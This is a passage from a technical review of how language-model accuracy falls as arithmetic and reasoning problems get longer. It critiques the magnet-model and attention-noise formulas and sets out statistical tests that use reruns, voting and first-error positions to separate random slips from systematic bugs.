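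With no couplings, each position is right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h)), and accuracy falls geometrically with length. At h = 2.5, the per-step accuracy is 99.3% and the half-length is 103. Adding random couplings with J₀ = 0.5 reduces the half-length to about 10. In a longer string, each position is coupled to more others, which push it in random directions, while the prompt's effect on it stays the same. Beyond some length, the random effects are stronger than the prompt's.

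Hou and colleagues proposed their explanation after the cliff had been observed, and its central assumption more or less guarantees one. Physicists usually divide the couplings by the square root of N, so that they weaken as the system grows. Hou and colleagues keep them at full strength and report that the cliff disappears with the usual scaling. They justify their choice by noting that attention lets every position in a transformer affect later ones, but acknowledge that they haven't derived it from how attention works. Their couplings also act equally in both directions, although a model writes its letters in order and a later letter can't affect an earlier one.

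The derivation of the fitted law from the magnet model also has a gap. For weak couplings, the theory gives an exponent with a term in N², and Hou and colleagues replaced it with an exponential that agrees with it only at first. When they calculated the model's accuracy exactly, they found that this substitution makes the half-length 15% to 30% too low and the drop in accuracy far too sharp.

The experiment and the theory also use different averages. The experiment counts correct answers, which estimates the ordinary mean of the success probabilities over problems. The theory calculates their geometric mean, which is lower whenever the probabilities differ. For two problems with success probabilities of 90% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 50% and the geometric mean is 30% (own calculation). The two means are nearly equal while accuracy is near 100% but differ around the cliff, which the theory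 is meant to explain. In the exact calculations, using the ordinary mean lengthened the half-length by 10% to 35%.

Those exact calculations stop at 19 positions because the number of right-and-wrong patterns doubles with each added position. They produce drops about as sharp as those in the steepest measured curves but don't reproduce the gentler ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's additions, which have a half-length of 344 digits, the model gives only approximations.

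## Eight tasks and a formula for accumulating attention noise

The magnet model treats each position as right or wrong and doesn't describe how a network makes a mistake. Raju and Netrapalli proposed a cause in January 2026, in a paper that later appeared at ICML 2026. They argue that a language model working through a long, repetitive task gives a little attention to parts of the text that don't matter. These small errors add up, and once the total passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. A model with a correct procedure could therefore still fail on long problems.

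They turned this idea into a formula with two adjustable numbers and tested it on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the same models as in their Tower of Hanoi test.

### The tasks

The length of a problem, c, can be any count that grows in proportion to the text the model has to process. One of the tasks is the Tower of Hanoi with relabelled disks, described earlier. The other seven are:

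- **List reversal.** The model writes out a list of c digits in reverse order.
- **Nested linear transformations.** The model starts with a number and, c times over, multiplies it by the next entry of one list and adds the next entry of another. Starting from 2 with the lists 9, 0, 1, 3 and −9, 1, 5, −9, it should get 9, 1, 6 and 9.
- **Dynamic programming.** This is the problem on which Dziri and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3 failed beyond five numbers, now with detailed pseudocode in the prompt.
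- **Plain addition.** The model adds two numbers of c digits by any method.
- **Addition with an imposed algorithm.** The prompt prescribes seven steps and asks for the result of each.
- **Binary addition.** The model adds two numbers of c bits.
- **Multiplication.** The model multiplies 7869 by a number of c digits. One factor is fixed, so the number of digit products grows in proportion to c, not to its square.

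The prompts for several of these tasks include the algorithm, and list reversal hardly needs one. Lack of a known procedure is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

### From attention to a formula

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. At each position, it scores the tokens in its context for relevance. A token's attention weight is proportional to e^score, and the weights add up to one. It then averages the tokens' vectors using these weights. To add one column of two numbers, for example, it should put nearly all the weight on the two digits in that column and the carry.

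The weights of irrelevant tokens are never exactly zero. Suppose the one relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of the others. Then 100 irrelevant tokens together receive 0.5% of the weight, but 10,000 receive 31% (own calculation). Raju and Netrapalli's derivation concerns errors in the weights rather than this dilution, but a longer context has a similar effect in both cases.

They make four assumptions:

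1. On a given task and prompt, the language model behaves like a small transformer that would solve the task perfectly if its parameters weren't slightly wrong. These parameters don't change with the length of the problem.
2. A small error in the network's final vector does no harm, because the network chooses the token nearest to that vector. The token is wrong only if the length of the error vector exceeds a threshold, τ.
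3. The largest error vector that occurs during a problem has q components, each an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v.
4. This variance grows with length as v = σ²c^(2α).

The exponent α depends on how errors from different tokens combine. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the variance of their total grows in proportion to c, so α = 1/2. If they are all in the same direction, the total grows in proportion to c and its variance in proportion to c², so α = 1. Raju and Netrapalli use α = 1.

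A problem comes out right if even its largest error stays below the threshold, so accuracy is the probability that

E₁² + E₂² + … + E_q² < τ².

Dividing both sides by v turns the left side into a sum of q squared standard normal variables, whose average is q. With the definition r = qσ²/τ², the right side becomes q/(rc²). Accuracy is therefore

A(c) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function, the same integral stopped at its second argument. The noise rate r is the average squared error on a problem of length one, as a fraction of the squared threshold. Accuracy drops at around c = 1/√r, where the average squared error reaches the threshold. The number q counts the directions in which the output can go wrong.

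In the constant-slip model, the language model has a new chance to fail at every step. Under this formula, a single random draw determines whether it gets the whole problem right, and the draw comes from a wider distribution when the problem is longer.

### The curve for two error directions

When q = 2, the formula reduces to

A(c) = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table shows this curve for r = 0.0001, next to a geometric curve that passes through the same point at 100 steps (own calculations).

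| Steps | Attention-noise formula | Geometric decay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Accuracy stays high for longer than under geometric decay and then falls faster. But on very long problems it falls more slowly, and the two curves cross again at about 1,000 steps. When rc² is large, accuracy is close to 1/(rc²), so doubling the length divides accuracy by about four.

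For other values, the tail falls as c^(−αq). The main text gives c^(−2αq), which would be twice as steep on a log-log plot, but an equation in the appendix and the direct calculation for q = 2 both imply c^(−αq).

This slow tail comes from the third assumption. A normal distribution centred on zero leaves some chance that the largest error in a very long problem is tiny. If errors at different positions were even partly independent, the largest of several hundred would rarely be near zero, and accuracy would fall faster. Raju and Netrapalli acknowledge they chose the normal distribution mainly for simplicity and another distribution would give a different formula.

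### Fits across the tasks

Raju and Netrapalli report good fits for all three models on every task except plain addition, where the formula fails for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also note that the formula overestimates Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on short lists in the reversal task. They found that a constant, independent error rate fits poorly, but they give no figures for this. The table shows the half-length of each fitted curve, calculated for this report from the fitted parameters, with q in brackets.

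| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| List reversal | 67 (4.2) | 72 (4.2) | 174 (1.8) |
| Nested linear transformations | 104 (13.9) | 51 (2.8) | 195 (1.0) |
| Dynamic programming | 90 (11.1) | 55 (4.2) | 85 (13.6) |
| Plain addition | 20 (1.5) | 19 (2.3) | fit fails (0.24) |
| Addition, imposed algorithm | 27 (3.5) | 36 (3.1) | 46 (0.56) |
| Binary addition | 12 (9.5) | 16 (5.2) | 15 (8.1) |
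| Multiplication | 8 (2.5) | 8 (5.5) | 12 (4.8) |

List reversal involves no arithmetic, yet Flash and DeepSeek-R1 fail half the time at around 70 digits. Binary addition is harder for all three models than decimal addition of the same length, although adding bits is simpler than adding digits. Both results suggest that the models have trouble keeping track of many similar symbols, as in the copying experiments of the previous section.

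The fitted values of q are harder to interpret. Raju and Netrapalli read q as roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. In nested linear transformations, each value lies between −9 and 9, which leaves 18 wrong values, so Flash's q of 13.9 seems plausible. But on the same task q is 2.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.0 for Pro. In binary addition, where each bit has only one wrong value, q lies between 5 and 10. In plain decimal addition, where each digit has nine wrong values, q is about 2 for the two models that the formula fits.

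The match needn't be exact, because the working contains other tokens that can go wrong, and q also reflects differences in how likely the various errors are. But q is higher where there are fewer wrong digits to choose from, so it seems safer to treat it as a measure of how sharply accuracy drops. On the ratio used in the previous section (the distance between the 80% and 20% points, divided by the half-length), geometric decay scores 2. The formula gives 0.33 for q = 13.9, 1.1 for q = 2 and 2.1 for q = 1 (own calculations). The same formula can describe a steep drop or a curve that falls no more sharply than geometric decay.

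### Gemini 2.5 Pro and plain addition

In the ICML summary of their work, Raju and Netrapalli call Pro's plain addition the "one significant exception". Pro's accuracy on this task varied erratically with the number of digits, and no values of r and q fit the results. They suspect that Pro uses different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. That would violate their first assumption, because the parameters of the small transformer would change with c.

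To test this, they wrote a prompt that forces the model to follow one algorithm. It avoids the word "addition", in case the word triggers a method learned in training. For 123 and 4567, the model has to:

1. Split the numbers into the lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, 7.
2. Reverse both lists.
3. Pair the digits as (3, 7), (2, 6), (1, 5) and (0, 4), filling the shorter list with a zero.
4. Add each pair, which gives 10, 8, 6 and 4.
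5. Carry the tens from left to right, which gives 0, 9, 6 and 4.
6. Reverse the result.
7. Join the digits into 4690.

With this prompt, Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula fitted all three models, including Pro. This supports their suspicion, which had led to a prediction that could have failed. It shows that Pro's irregular accuracy depends on how it does the task and isn't a fixed feature of adding long numbers.

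But the new prompt changes more than the algorithm. Pro also has to write the digits out separately, which might prevent it from misreading a long number, and show every intermediate result. If Pro had been using one algorithm throughout but thinking less carefully at some lengths, the stricter format could have produced the same improvement in fit by evening out its effort.

The restored fit is also odd because its q is 0.56, and a model can't make errors in a fractional number of directions. On the fitted curve, Pro's accuracy is 95% at 10 digits, 80% at 17 and 50% at 46, and doesn't fall to 20% until about 240. The curve's steepness ratio is 4.9, so it is much flatter than geometric decay (own calculations). It doesn't show the sharp drop that the attention-noise account was meant to explain.

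We would expect a flat curve from a mixture of easy and hard problems, or of careful and careless runs. Pro may have followed the prescribed steps in some runs and taken shortcuts in others. If so, the formula fitted even though the model was still not using a single procedure, so a good fit is weak evidence for the first assumption.

The algorithm imposed by the prompt raised the half-length from 20 to 27 digits for Flash and from 19 to 36 for DeepSeek-R1. Pro has no valid half-length for plain addition here, but Hou and colleagues measured 344 digits with a different prompt. Pro's 46 digits with the imposed algorithm would be a large drop from that. Reversing the lists can't be the main reason for the drop, because Pro's fitted curve for list reversal is almost 100% at 46 digits. So Pro probably has a better way of adding than the one in the prompt, but that doesn't mean it switches between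 methods.

Hou and colleagues' data also make the switching hypothesis less certain. They tested Pro on 24,830 plain additions and fitted its accuracy with a smooth curve. If Pro changed algorithms at particular lengths, they might have seen jumps there too. However, the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Hou and colleagues put ten additions in each prompt, for instance, and Flash's half-length in their experiment was 79 digits, four times as long as in Raju and Netrapalli's. Some difference in the set-up evidently has a large effect on accuracy, and it could also determine whether Pro's accuracy is erratic.

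Combining results from two versions of the prompt could also explain the irregularity, but probably doesn't. The worked example in the first version of the plain-addition prompt contained a typing error, and Raju and Netrapalli pooled the results from before and after they corrected it. Under their theory each prompt has its own r and q, so pooled results could be irregular if the two versions covered different lengths. But accuracy was similar with both versions, and Flash's pooled results fitted the formula. They marked the prompts with the error in their public data, so anyone can check.

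Raju and Netrapalli infer a change of procedure from the shape of the accuracy curve alone. The inference would be more convincing if accuracy dipped at the same lengths on a new set of problems, and if Pro's working showed a different method at those lengths than at others.

The curve gives little information about what went wrong, as an error on their conference slides shows. An unnamed model added 9627541239 and 2928938366 and answered 12556479065. The correct answer is 12556479605. The model's answer has all the right digits, including those that depend on a carry, but the 6 and the 0 near the end are swapped. This looks more like losing one's place than a mistake in adding, although it is only one example.

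### How much the fits support attention noise

Raju and Netrapalli checked how well other values of α fit. They used mean chi-squared, the squared distance between measured and fitted accuracies in units of the measurement uncertainty, averaged over all models and tasks. It was 0.49 at both α = 1/2 and α = 1, with a minimum of 0.48 at α = 0.74, and rose only to 0.71 at α = 0.25 and 0.61 at α = 2. These fits are too similar to show whether attention errors cancel or reinforce one another, which is the main thing α describes.

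They prefer α = 1 because it keeps q small enough to interpret. But halving α roughly quadruples q, because the steepness of the curve depends mainly on α²q (own calculation). For Pro on nested linear transformations, q was 1.01 with α = 1 and 3.7 with α = 1/2. The number of error directions depends heavily on the assumed value of α, which can't be tested with the data.

Raju and Netrapalli attribute the "noise" to averaging over different problems. They hold that sampling temperature plays no role in their analysis, because the network computes the same output vector each time it gets the same input. On that view, the model either always solves a given problem or always fails it, so its errors aren't slips and a majority vote wouldn't remove them. This account must be incomplete for thinking models, which sample long stretches of working before they answer. In the experiments by Shojaee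 and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved the same eight-disk Hanoi puzzle in some runs but not in others.

The fourth assumption, that the noise grows with length, also needs separate evidence. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) models a language model's count as the true number plus normal noise, with a standard deviation proportional to that number. If the answer is this noisy value rounded to the nearest whole number, the model is the q = 1 case of Raju and Netrapalli's formula (own comparison). But according to the paper, noise of this kind "does not follow from attention averaging alone".

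Experiments that look inside a model can test the mechanism more directly. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, add three ten-digit numbers, and studied its internal activity as it wrote each digit from left to right. In this order, the model has to estimate each carry before it has written the digits for the columns that produce it. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the total passing into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

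They found that the model's activity varied smoothly with this total, and that errors were most common when the total was close to a whole number. At 1.98, for example, a small disturbance can turn a carry of 1 into a carry of 2. This supports the idea that errors occur when noise crosses a threshold, but that alone doesn't explain a sudden drop in accuracy. If the noise stays the same size, every column has about the same chance of falling near a threshold, and accuracy falls roughly geometrically as columns are added. The drop is steeper only if the noise grows with the length of the numbers.

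The errors in this small model are also partly predictable from the numbers in the problem. Raju and Netrapalli could sort their additions by how close the carries come to a threshold and see whether accuracy differs. Their models may show no such effect, because a model that thinks before it answers can work from right to left instead of estimating carries.

Evidence from memory tasks counts against misdirected attention as the source of errors. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) examines why a model confuses the item it should recall with a similar one nearby. The model's attention may fall partly on the wrong item, or it may be on the right item while the content of other recent items interferes inside the network. In every model tested, the results favoured interference. Recalling an item differs from adding a column, but both require a model to pick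 one token out of many similar ones. Either explanation would produce much the same accuracy curve.

A third group started from attention and arrived at yet another formula. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested models on puzzles in which they had to find a sequence of operations that rearranges a list into a given order. They assume that the step error rate rises in a straight line as the working gets longer, because attention spreads over more and more text. With a starting rate of ε₀ and an increase of g per step, the probability of a flawless run of m steps is at most about

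exp(−ε₀m − g × m(m + 1)/2).

For GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% at 10 steps to 34% at 30. This corresponds to an error rate that starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step (own calculation). They measured how quickly attention spreads out, which accounts for only about 11% of the required increase. They attribute the rest to a loss of attention on the important tokens, but didn't measure that loss. Like Raju and Netrapalli, they estimated their error rates from the overall accuracy curve, not from individual steps.

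### Telling the two cliff laws apart

Raju and Netrapalli's formula and the double-exponential law both have two adjustable numbers, and both can describe accuracy that stays high and then drops steeply. Neither group tested its formula against the other's. In the table, both curves pass through 80% accuracy at 75 steps and 20% at 143 (own calculations, with q = 4 in the attention-noise formula).

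| Steps | Attention-noise formula | Double-exponential law |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99.97% | 94% |
| 75 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 50% | 61% |
| 143 | 20% | 20% |
| 200 | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 1.5% | under 0.001% |

The curves differ by at most about 11 percentage points in the middle, where most experiments collect data. With 200 problems at a single length, the uncertainty is about 7 points either way, so distinguishing the laws would require testing several lengths or using larger samples. The difference is much clearer on long problems. Out of 1,000 problems of 200 steps, the attention-noise formula predicts 67 correct answers and the double-exponential law predicts one.

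Short problems also help distinguish the two formulas. At 40 steps, the attention-noise formula predicts almost no errors in 1,000 problems, while the double-exponential law predicts about 58. But other failures, such as answers in the wrong format, can occur at any length and would make the noise formula look worse than it is. Flash's unexpected errors on short lists may be of this kind.

At long lengths, by contrast, a few unusually easy problems, such as sums with few carries, would keep accuracy above zero and produce a slow tail whatever law the other problems follow. A slow tail would therefore favour the attention-noise formula only if the problems at each length were about equally hard. List reversal with random digits comes closer to meeting this condition than addition does.

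Splitting a long problem into separate prompts is another test. Under the double-exponential law, splitting always improves accuracy as long as dividing and joining the pieces introduces no errors. Under the attention-noise formula, it helps around the cliff but not far beyond it. With q = 2 and r = 0.0001, a 200-step problem succeeds 22% of the time in one run and 40% in two runs of 100, while a 400-step problem succeeds 6.1% of the time in one run and 4.9% in two runs of 200 (own calculations, assuming the runs are independent). Detecting a difference as small as the last one would take many thousands of problems, so measuring the tail directly is easier.

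Both groups have published their data, so fitting each formula to the other group's results would take very little work. If neither group's longest problems yielded enough correct answers to show which formula fits better, testing a few thousand more problems at two or three times the half-length would probably be enough. Even a clearly better fit would establish only the shape of the curve. The double-exponential law came from fitting data, and the attention-noise formula would still hold if something other than attention caused errors with the same distribution.

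### Tagging digits with powers of x

If models attend to the wrong digits, labelling each digit with its place should help. Raju and Netrapalli tried this on multiplication with a prompt that turns both numbers into polynomials. In their example, 34 becomes 4 + 3x and 25 becomes 5 + 2x. The power of x labels each digit's place, so the model can find a digit by its label instead of counting positions.

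It multiplies the polynomials one coefficient at a time:

- The constant term is 4 × 5 = 20.
- The coefficient of x is 4 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 23.
- The coefficient of x² is 3 × 2 = 6.

The model carries only after that. It keeps the 0 of 20 and carries the 2, which turns 23 into 25. It then keeps the 5 and carries the 2, which turns 6 into 8, so the answer is 850.

With this prompt, Flash did much better and outperformed Pro, which used the ordinary prompt. Flash's fitted noise rate r fell from 0.0220 to 0.0038, and its half-length rose from about 8 digits to 17, compared with 12 for Pro (the half-lengths are this report's calculations). Raju and Netrapalli tested the new prompt only with Flash.

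They present the improvement as an application of their theory, but the new prompt changes more than the labels. The ordinary prompt asks for four partial products and their sum, but not for the carries or column totals. Dziri and colleagues' scratchpads compressed the final addition in the same way. The polynomial prompt breaks that addition into separate written lines and postpones all carrying until the products are complete. It also warns that converting between numbers and polynomials is error-prone and tells the model to check that it hasn't omitted or repeated any digits.

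Each of these changes could reduce errors even if attention worked perfectly. To isolate the effect of the labels, Raju and Netrapalli could keep the same algorithm and warnings but list the coefficients without labels. They could also keep the labels but scramble their order, so that they no longer indicate each digit's place. If accuracy stayed high in both versions, the improvement would be due to the more detailed procedure.

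## Measurements that separate slips from a wrong procedure

A wrong procedure can produce the same straight line on the log plot as random slips. Suppose a model adds long numbers correctly, except that it always writes a wrong digit when the two digits in a column add up to 14. Five of the 100 possible digit pairs do so (5 and 9, 6 and 8, 7 and 7, 8 and 6, 9 and 5). With random digits, the model gets 5% of columns wrong on average, so it gets 0.95^n of its n-column additions right. A model that uses a correct procedure but slips at random on 5% of columns has the same accuracy curve.

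The two models differ when they attempt the same problem again. Testing more lengths or more problems can't separate them, because their curves agree everywhere. Splitting the problem into separate prompts doesn't help either, because the pieces contain the same columns as the whole.

### Running each problem more than once

Both models solve 60% of ten-column additions. If the errors are slips, the two runs are independent, so a model gets both right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of problems. If the errors come from a wrong procedure, both runs succeed on the same problems, so a model gets both right on 60%. With 100 problems, the sampling uncertainty is about ±10 problems, so two runs of each problem are enough to tell these extreme cases apart (own calculations). The runs need a temperature above 0, or they will hardly differ.

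Voting widens the gap between the two models. If we take the most common answer from nine runs, the slipping model's accuracy rises from 60% to over 99%, while the other model's stays at 60%. The right answer only needs more votes than any single wrong answer. At 50 columns, the slipping model is right in only 8% of runs, but no particular wrong answer turns up in more than about 1 run in 500, even if every slip changes a digit by just one (own calculations). With enough runs, voting therefore still picks the right answer.

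Wrong answers also help tell the two models apart. When two runs of the same ten-column problem both fail, the slipping model gives the same wrong answer in both about 3% of the time (own calculation, again with slips of one). The model with the bug gives the same wrong answer every time, provided it always writes the same wrong digit.

By these tests, GPT-4.1-mini's errors on single Tower of Hanoi moves were mostly slips, since none of 10,000 moves failed in both runs. Gemma 3 12B's errors on the running total were mostly not slips, since voting hardly reduced them.

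### The spread of success rates

More runs per problem help separate slips from a wrong procedure. The table shows the expected results for 100 ten-column additions, each run eight times (own calculations, rounded). The third model has a bug that causes errors in 2.5% of columns, and it also slips on 2.5% of columns.

| Cause of errors | Never right | Right in some runs | Right in all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
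| Slips, 5% | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Bug, 5% | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Bug and slips, 2.5% each | 22 | 67 | 10 |

All three models average 60%. Voting would raise the third model's accuracy to 78%, the share of problems that don't trigger the bug (0.975^10). An experimenter could therefore split one geometric curve into two by plotting accuracy against length with and without voting. The curve with voting shows the effect of the bug, and the ratio of the two curves shows the effect of the slips.

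A single number can summarize the spread. If s is the average accuracy, let

ρ = (variance of the success rates across problems) / (s(1 − s)).

The value of ρ is 0 if every problem has the same success rate and 1 if the model solves each problem either always or never. The chance that two runs on one problem are both right is s² + ρs(1 − s). In the example, this is 36% for slips and 60% for the bug. For the mixed model, ρ is 0.44 (own calculation).

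Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, borrow this measure, ρ, from survey research, where members of one household tend to give similar answers. They calculated it from published records of Llama 3 models' 10,000 attempts at each problem. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, ρ was 0.47 for the 8B model and 0.41 for the 70B model. On MATH's competition problems, it was 0.48 and 0.61, respectively.

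Values like these don't show that half of Llama 3's errors come from bugs. The problems in both sets vary in length and difficulty, which is enough to push ρ well above 0 in a model that only slips. The problems must all have the same number of steps and be of the same kind, as random ten-column additions are, for ρ to help distinguish slips from bugs.

The test also assumes that each problem has a stable success rate. Bay and Yearick checked this for Llama-3.2-1B, using five sessions of 256 attempts at each of 500 competition problems. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce. Runs of the same problem were therefore close to independent draws at that problem's rate.

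If ρ is the correlation between runs on the same problem, n runs on one problem are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent observations of average accuracy. When ρ is 0.5, eight runs on each of 50 problems estimate average accuracy about as precisely as single runs on 89 separate problems, not 400 (own calculation). Adding new problems is therefore a better way to make an accuracy curve more precise than rerunning old ones, though reruns help identify the kind of errors behind the curve.

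With few runs per problem, the success counts vary by chance alone. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) handles this by assuming that the true success rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, and fitting it directly to the counts. A beta curve can describe a model that only slips, with all rates close together, or one with a consistent bug, with rates clustered at 0 and 1. It fits the mixed model poorly, because that model's success rate is 0% on one group of problems and 78% on another. Plotting the raw counts would show the two groups.

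Problems that a model almost never solves have the most influence on results over many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the logarithm of the share of problems solved at least once approaches zero as a power of the number of attempts only if the distribution of success rates also follows a power law near zero. The unsolved share then shrinks slowly, whereas a constant slip rate would shrink it by the same factor with every attempt and a consistent bug would leave it unchanged. A slow decline implies many problems with small but non-zero success rates, so neither simple explanation fits.

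Real spreads often look mixed. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, several recent models attempted 25 tasks eight times each. In one setting, the model listed as Sol passed 8 tasks every time, 5 tasks never, and 12 tasks in some runs only. A model with the same success rate on every task would need a rate of about 87% to pass 8 of the 25 every time, but about 18% to fail 5 of them every time (own calculations). The spread therefore rules out a single success rate for all 25 tasks, but it doesn't identify a bug, because the tasks surely differ in difficulty.

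### What voting gains show

Voting over enough runs solves the problems where the right answer is the most common one and fails on all the others. Bay and Yearick found that Llama-3-8B solved 77% of GSM8K problems in a single run and 87% after voting, although it produced the right answer to nearly every problem at least once in 10,000 runs. So on about an eighth of the problems, the model could reach the right answer but gave one particular wrong answer more often.

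Llama-3.2-1B shows both effects more strongly. On the 500 competition problems, it was right in about 27% of single runs and 45% after voting, and voting stopped helping after about 64 runs. Only 20% of the problems were solved correctly in more than half of the runs. The other 25 percentage points of the 45% came from problems where most runs failed but the wrong answers were scattered, as slips would be. On another 43% of the problems, the right answer appeared among the 256 runs but a wrong answer was more common. Some of those rare right answers may be lucky guesses, so the model may not have known how to solve all of these problems.

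Arbuzov and colleagues argue that errors on key tokens are mostly "idiosyncratic", meaning that they differ between samples. They cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K from voting, which takes the most common of several answers. A gain that large does show that many of the errors varied between runs, but it isn't evidence against the exponential formula, as they also claim. They reason that if errors compounded uniformly, more samples would only produce more failures. In the addition example, however, slips compound at a constant rate and accuracy falls as 0.95^n, yet voting still raises it from 60% to over 99%.

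Their formula also overstates the gain. They write that with m independent samples, the error rate on key tokens falls from e to e^m. But e^m is the chance that all m samples are wrong, and a vote can go wrong even if some samples are right. With e = 0.2 and five samples, all five are wrong 0.03% of the time, while at least three are wrong 5.8% of the time (own calculation), which is the error rate after voting if the wrong samples all agree.

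They distinguish idiosyncratic errors from systematic ones, which they attribute to gaps in knowledge. They admit, however, that they have no quantitative way to tell in advance which kind a task will produce, and can only observe afterwards whether voting helped. Their claim therefore only describes tasks where voting works, and somebody still has to rerun the problems to find the type of error on a new arithmetic task.

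### Separating the errors that vary from those that repeat

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs to divide a model's total error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes between runs. They call the share due to variance "error-incoherence". They tested Claude 4 Sonnet, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

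This suggests that failures in long runs are more like slips, but incoherence doesn't measure what share of errors are slips. In the programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues score each automatic test of the model's code as passed or failed. If every test has the same chance a of passing in each run, the error is 1 − a and its variance is a(1 − a), so incoherence equals a. A model that only slips would score 0.60 when its accuracy is 60% and 0.08 when its accuracy is 8% (own calculations). Its errors would therefore seem more consistent as longer problems lowered its accuracy, even though they were all still slips.

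Their comparison of runs on the same task avoids much of this difficulty. They split each task's runs at the median number of actions. Both groups scored about the same, but the longer runs were clearly more incoherent. For pass-or-fail results, incoherence equals a(1 − ρ), where a is the average pass rate, so higher incoherence at the same pass rate means a lower ρ (own derivation). The longer runs therefore seem to have failed less consistently. However, a model's uncertainty about its next action may lead to more actions, so run length need not be the cause. The tasks also don't repeat one operation, so these results can't give a slip rate per step.

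### Errors that the input fixes

An error can recur on every run without being a bug. A model's calculation depends on every token in the prompt, and some combinations of numbers and wording may happen to produce a wrong digit. The same prompt then produces the same error each time, even at a temperature above 0 if the wrong digit is much more likely than the right one. Raju and Netrapalli's attention noise is of this kind. Rerunning the prompt would make such an error look like a bug, although no rule connects the problems that fail.

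An experimenter has to change the problem to tell the two apart. For each of the three causes, the table shows what should happen to a ten-column addition that has failed once if that cause is responsible for all errors. "Often right" means right about 60% of the time. In the last row, no column of the new digits adds up to 14.

| New attempt | Slips | Noise fixed by the input | Bug |
|---|---|---|---|
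| Same prompt | Often right | Same error | Same error |
| New wording, same numbers | Often right | Often right | Same error |
| New numbers, trigger kept | Often right | Often right | Wrong again |
| New numbers, trigger removed | Often right | Often right | Right |

The new wording must differ enough to disturb the noise but not so much that the model switches to another method. Accuracy changed a good deal when Raju and Netrapalli imposed an addition algorithm, so a prompt that prescribes new steps would be a poor choice. Changing an irrelevant sentence before the problem, or swapping the two numbers, would be safer. Hägele and colleagues did something similar with their multiple-choice questions by giving each sample different worked examples, so their variance on those questions includes errors that depend on the rest of the prompt as well as those from random sampling.

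The experimenter usually doesn't know the trigger in advance. In a set of 1,000 ten-column additions, each of the 100 digit pairs occurs about 100 times (own calculation), so a pair that always fails would be easy to spot if each column is graded separately. Among less obvious features, such as the length of a carry chain, some will seem to predict errors by chance, but the experimenter can check whether they still do so on new problems. Brown and VanLehn's standard for schoolchildren was stricter, since a bug also had to predict the exact wrong digits.

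The strongest evidence for a bug links the inputs that fail to a cause inside the model and to a fix. Qiu and colleagues made these links for long carries in their small transformers, but few studies of large models have done so.

### Where the first error occurs

If a model shows its working, we can measure the step error rate directly. At step k, it is

(runs with their first error at step k) / (runs with no error before step k).

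Slips with a constant probability produce the same error rate at every step. The bug in the addition example does too, if we average over many random problems, because its trigger is equally likely in every column. To separate them, we need to run one problem repeatedly. The bug always causes its first error in the same column, while two failed runs with a 5% slip rate have their first error in the same column only about 10% of the time (own calculation).

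Leaving successful runs out of the denominator distorts the error rate. Every failed run contains an error, so the rate must reach 100% by the last step at which one occurs. The table shows this for ten-column additions with a constant 5% slip rate (own calculations).

| Column | Rate among all runs still correct | Rate among failed runs only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 5% | 19% |
| 9 | 5% | 51% |
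| 10 | 5% | 100% |

Someone who left out the successful runs would conclude that the model gets worse as it goes on.

A plain count of first errors is misleading in the opposite direction. More runs are still correct at the start than at the end, so more first errors occur early even if the error rate is constant. In a 100-column addition with a 5% chance of a slip in each column, the average first error comes at column 19 (own calculation), which could be mistaken for evidence that the opening columns are harder.

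*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) collected first-error positions from 14 models on mathematical problems and found a pronounced peak at steps 3 to 5. It takes the peak as evidence that early wrong turns are the main cause of failure. Many solutions have probably failed or finished long before step 20, so a low count of first errors there is weak evidence about the risk of a late step. But if the error rate were constant, first errors would be most common at step 1, so the first two steps do seem safer than the next few, perhaps because they often restate the problem.

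Comparing first-error positions across problem lengths is more revealing. With a constant error rate per step, the average first error among failed runs comes later in longer problems, as in the Tower of Hanoi calculation. *seqBench* (2025), a benchmark with an adjustable number of reasoning steps, found instead that first errors tended to come earlier when the problem required more steps, and also when the prompt contained more distracting facts. If the positions are counted in steps, and not as a share of the whole path, a constant rate can't explain why first errors came earlier in longer problems, so the model must be more error-prone near the start of a longer problem, as some models also seemed to be in the Hanoi puzzle with eight disks.

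Some researchers instead compare the error rate after a correct step with the rate after a wrong one. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo and colleagues report rates of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. They interpret the difference as evidence that errors propagate, but rightly leave the 8.9% figure out of their bound on flawless runs, since no step in a flawless run follows an error.

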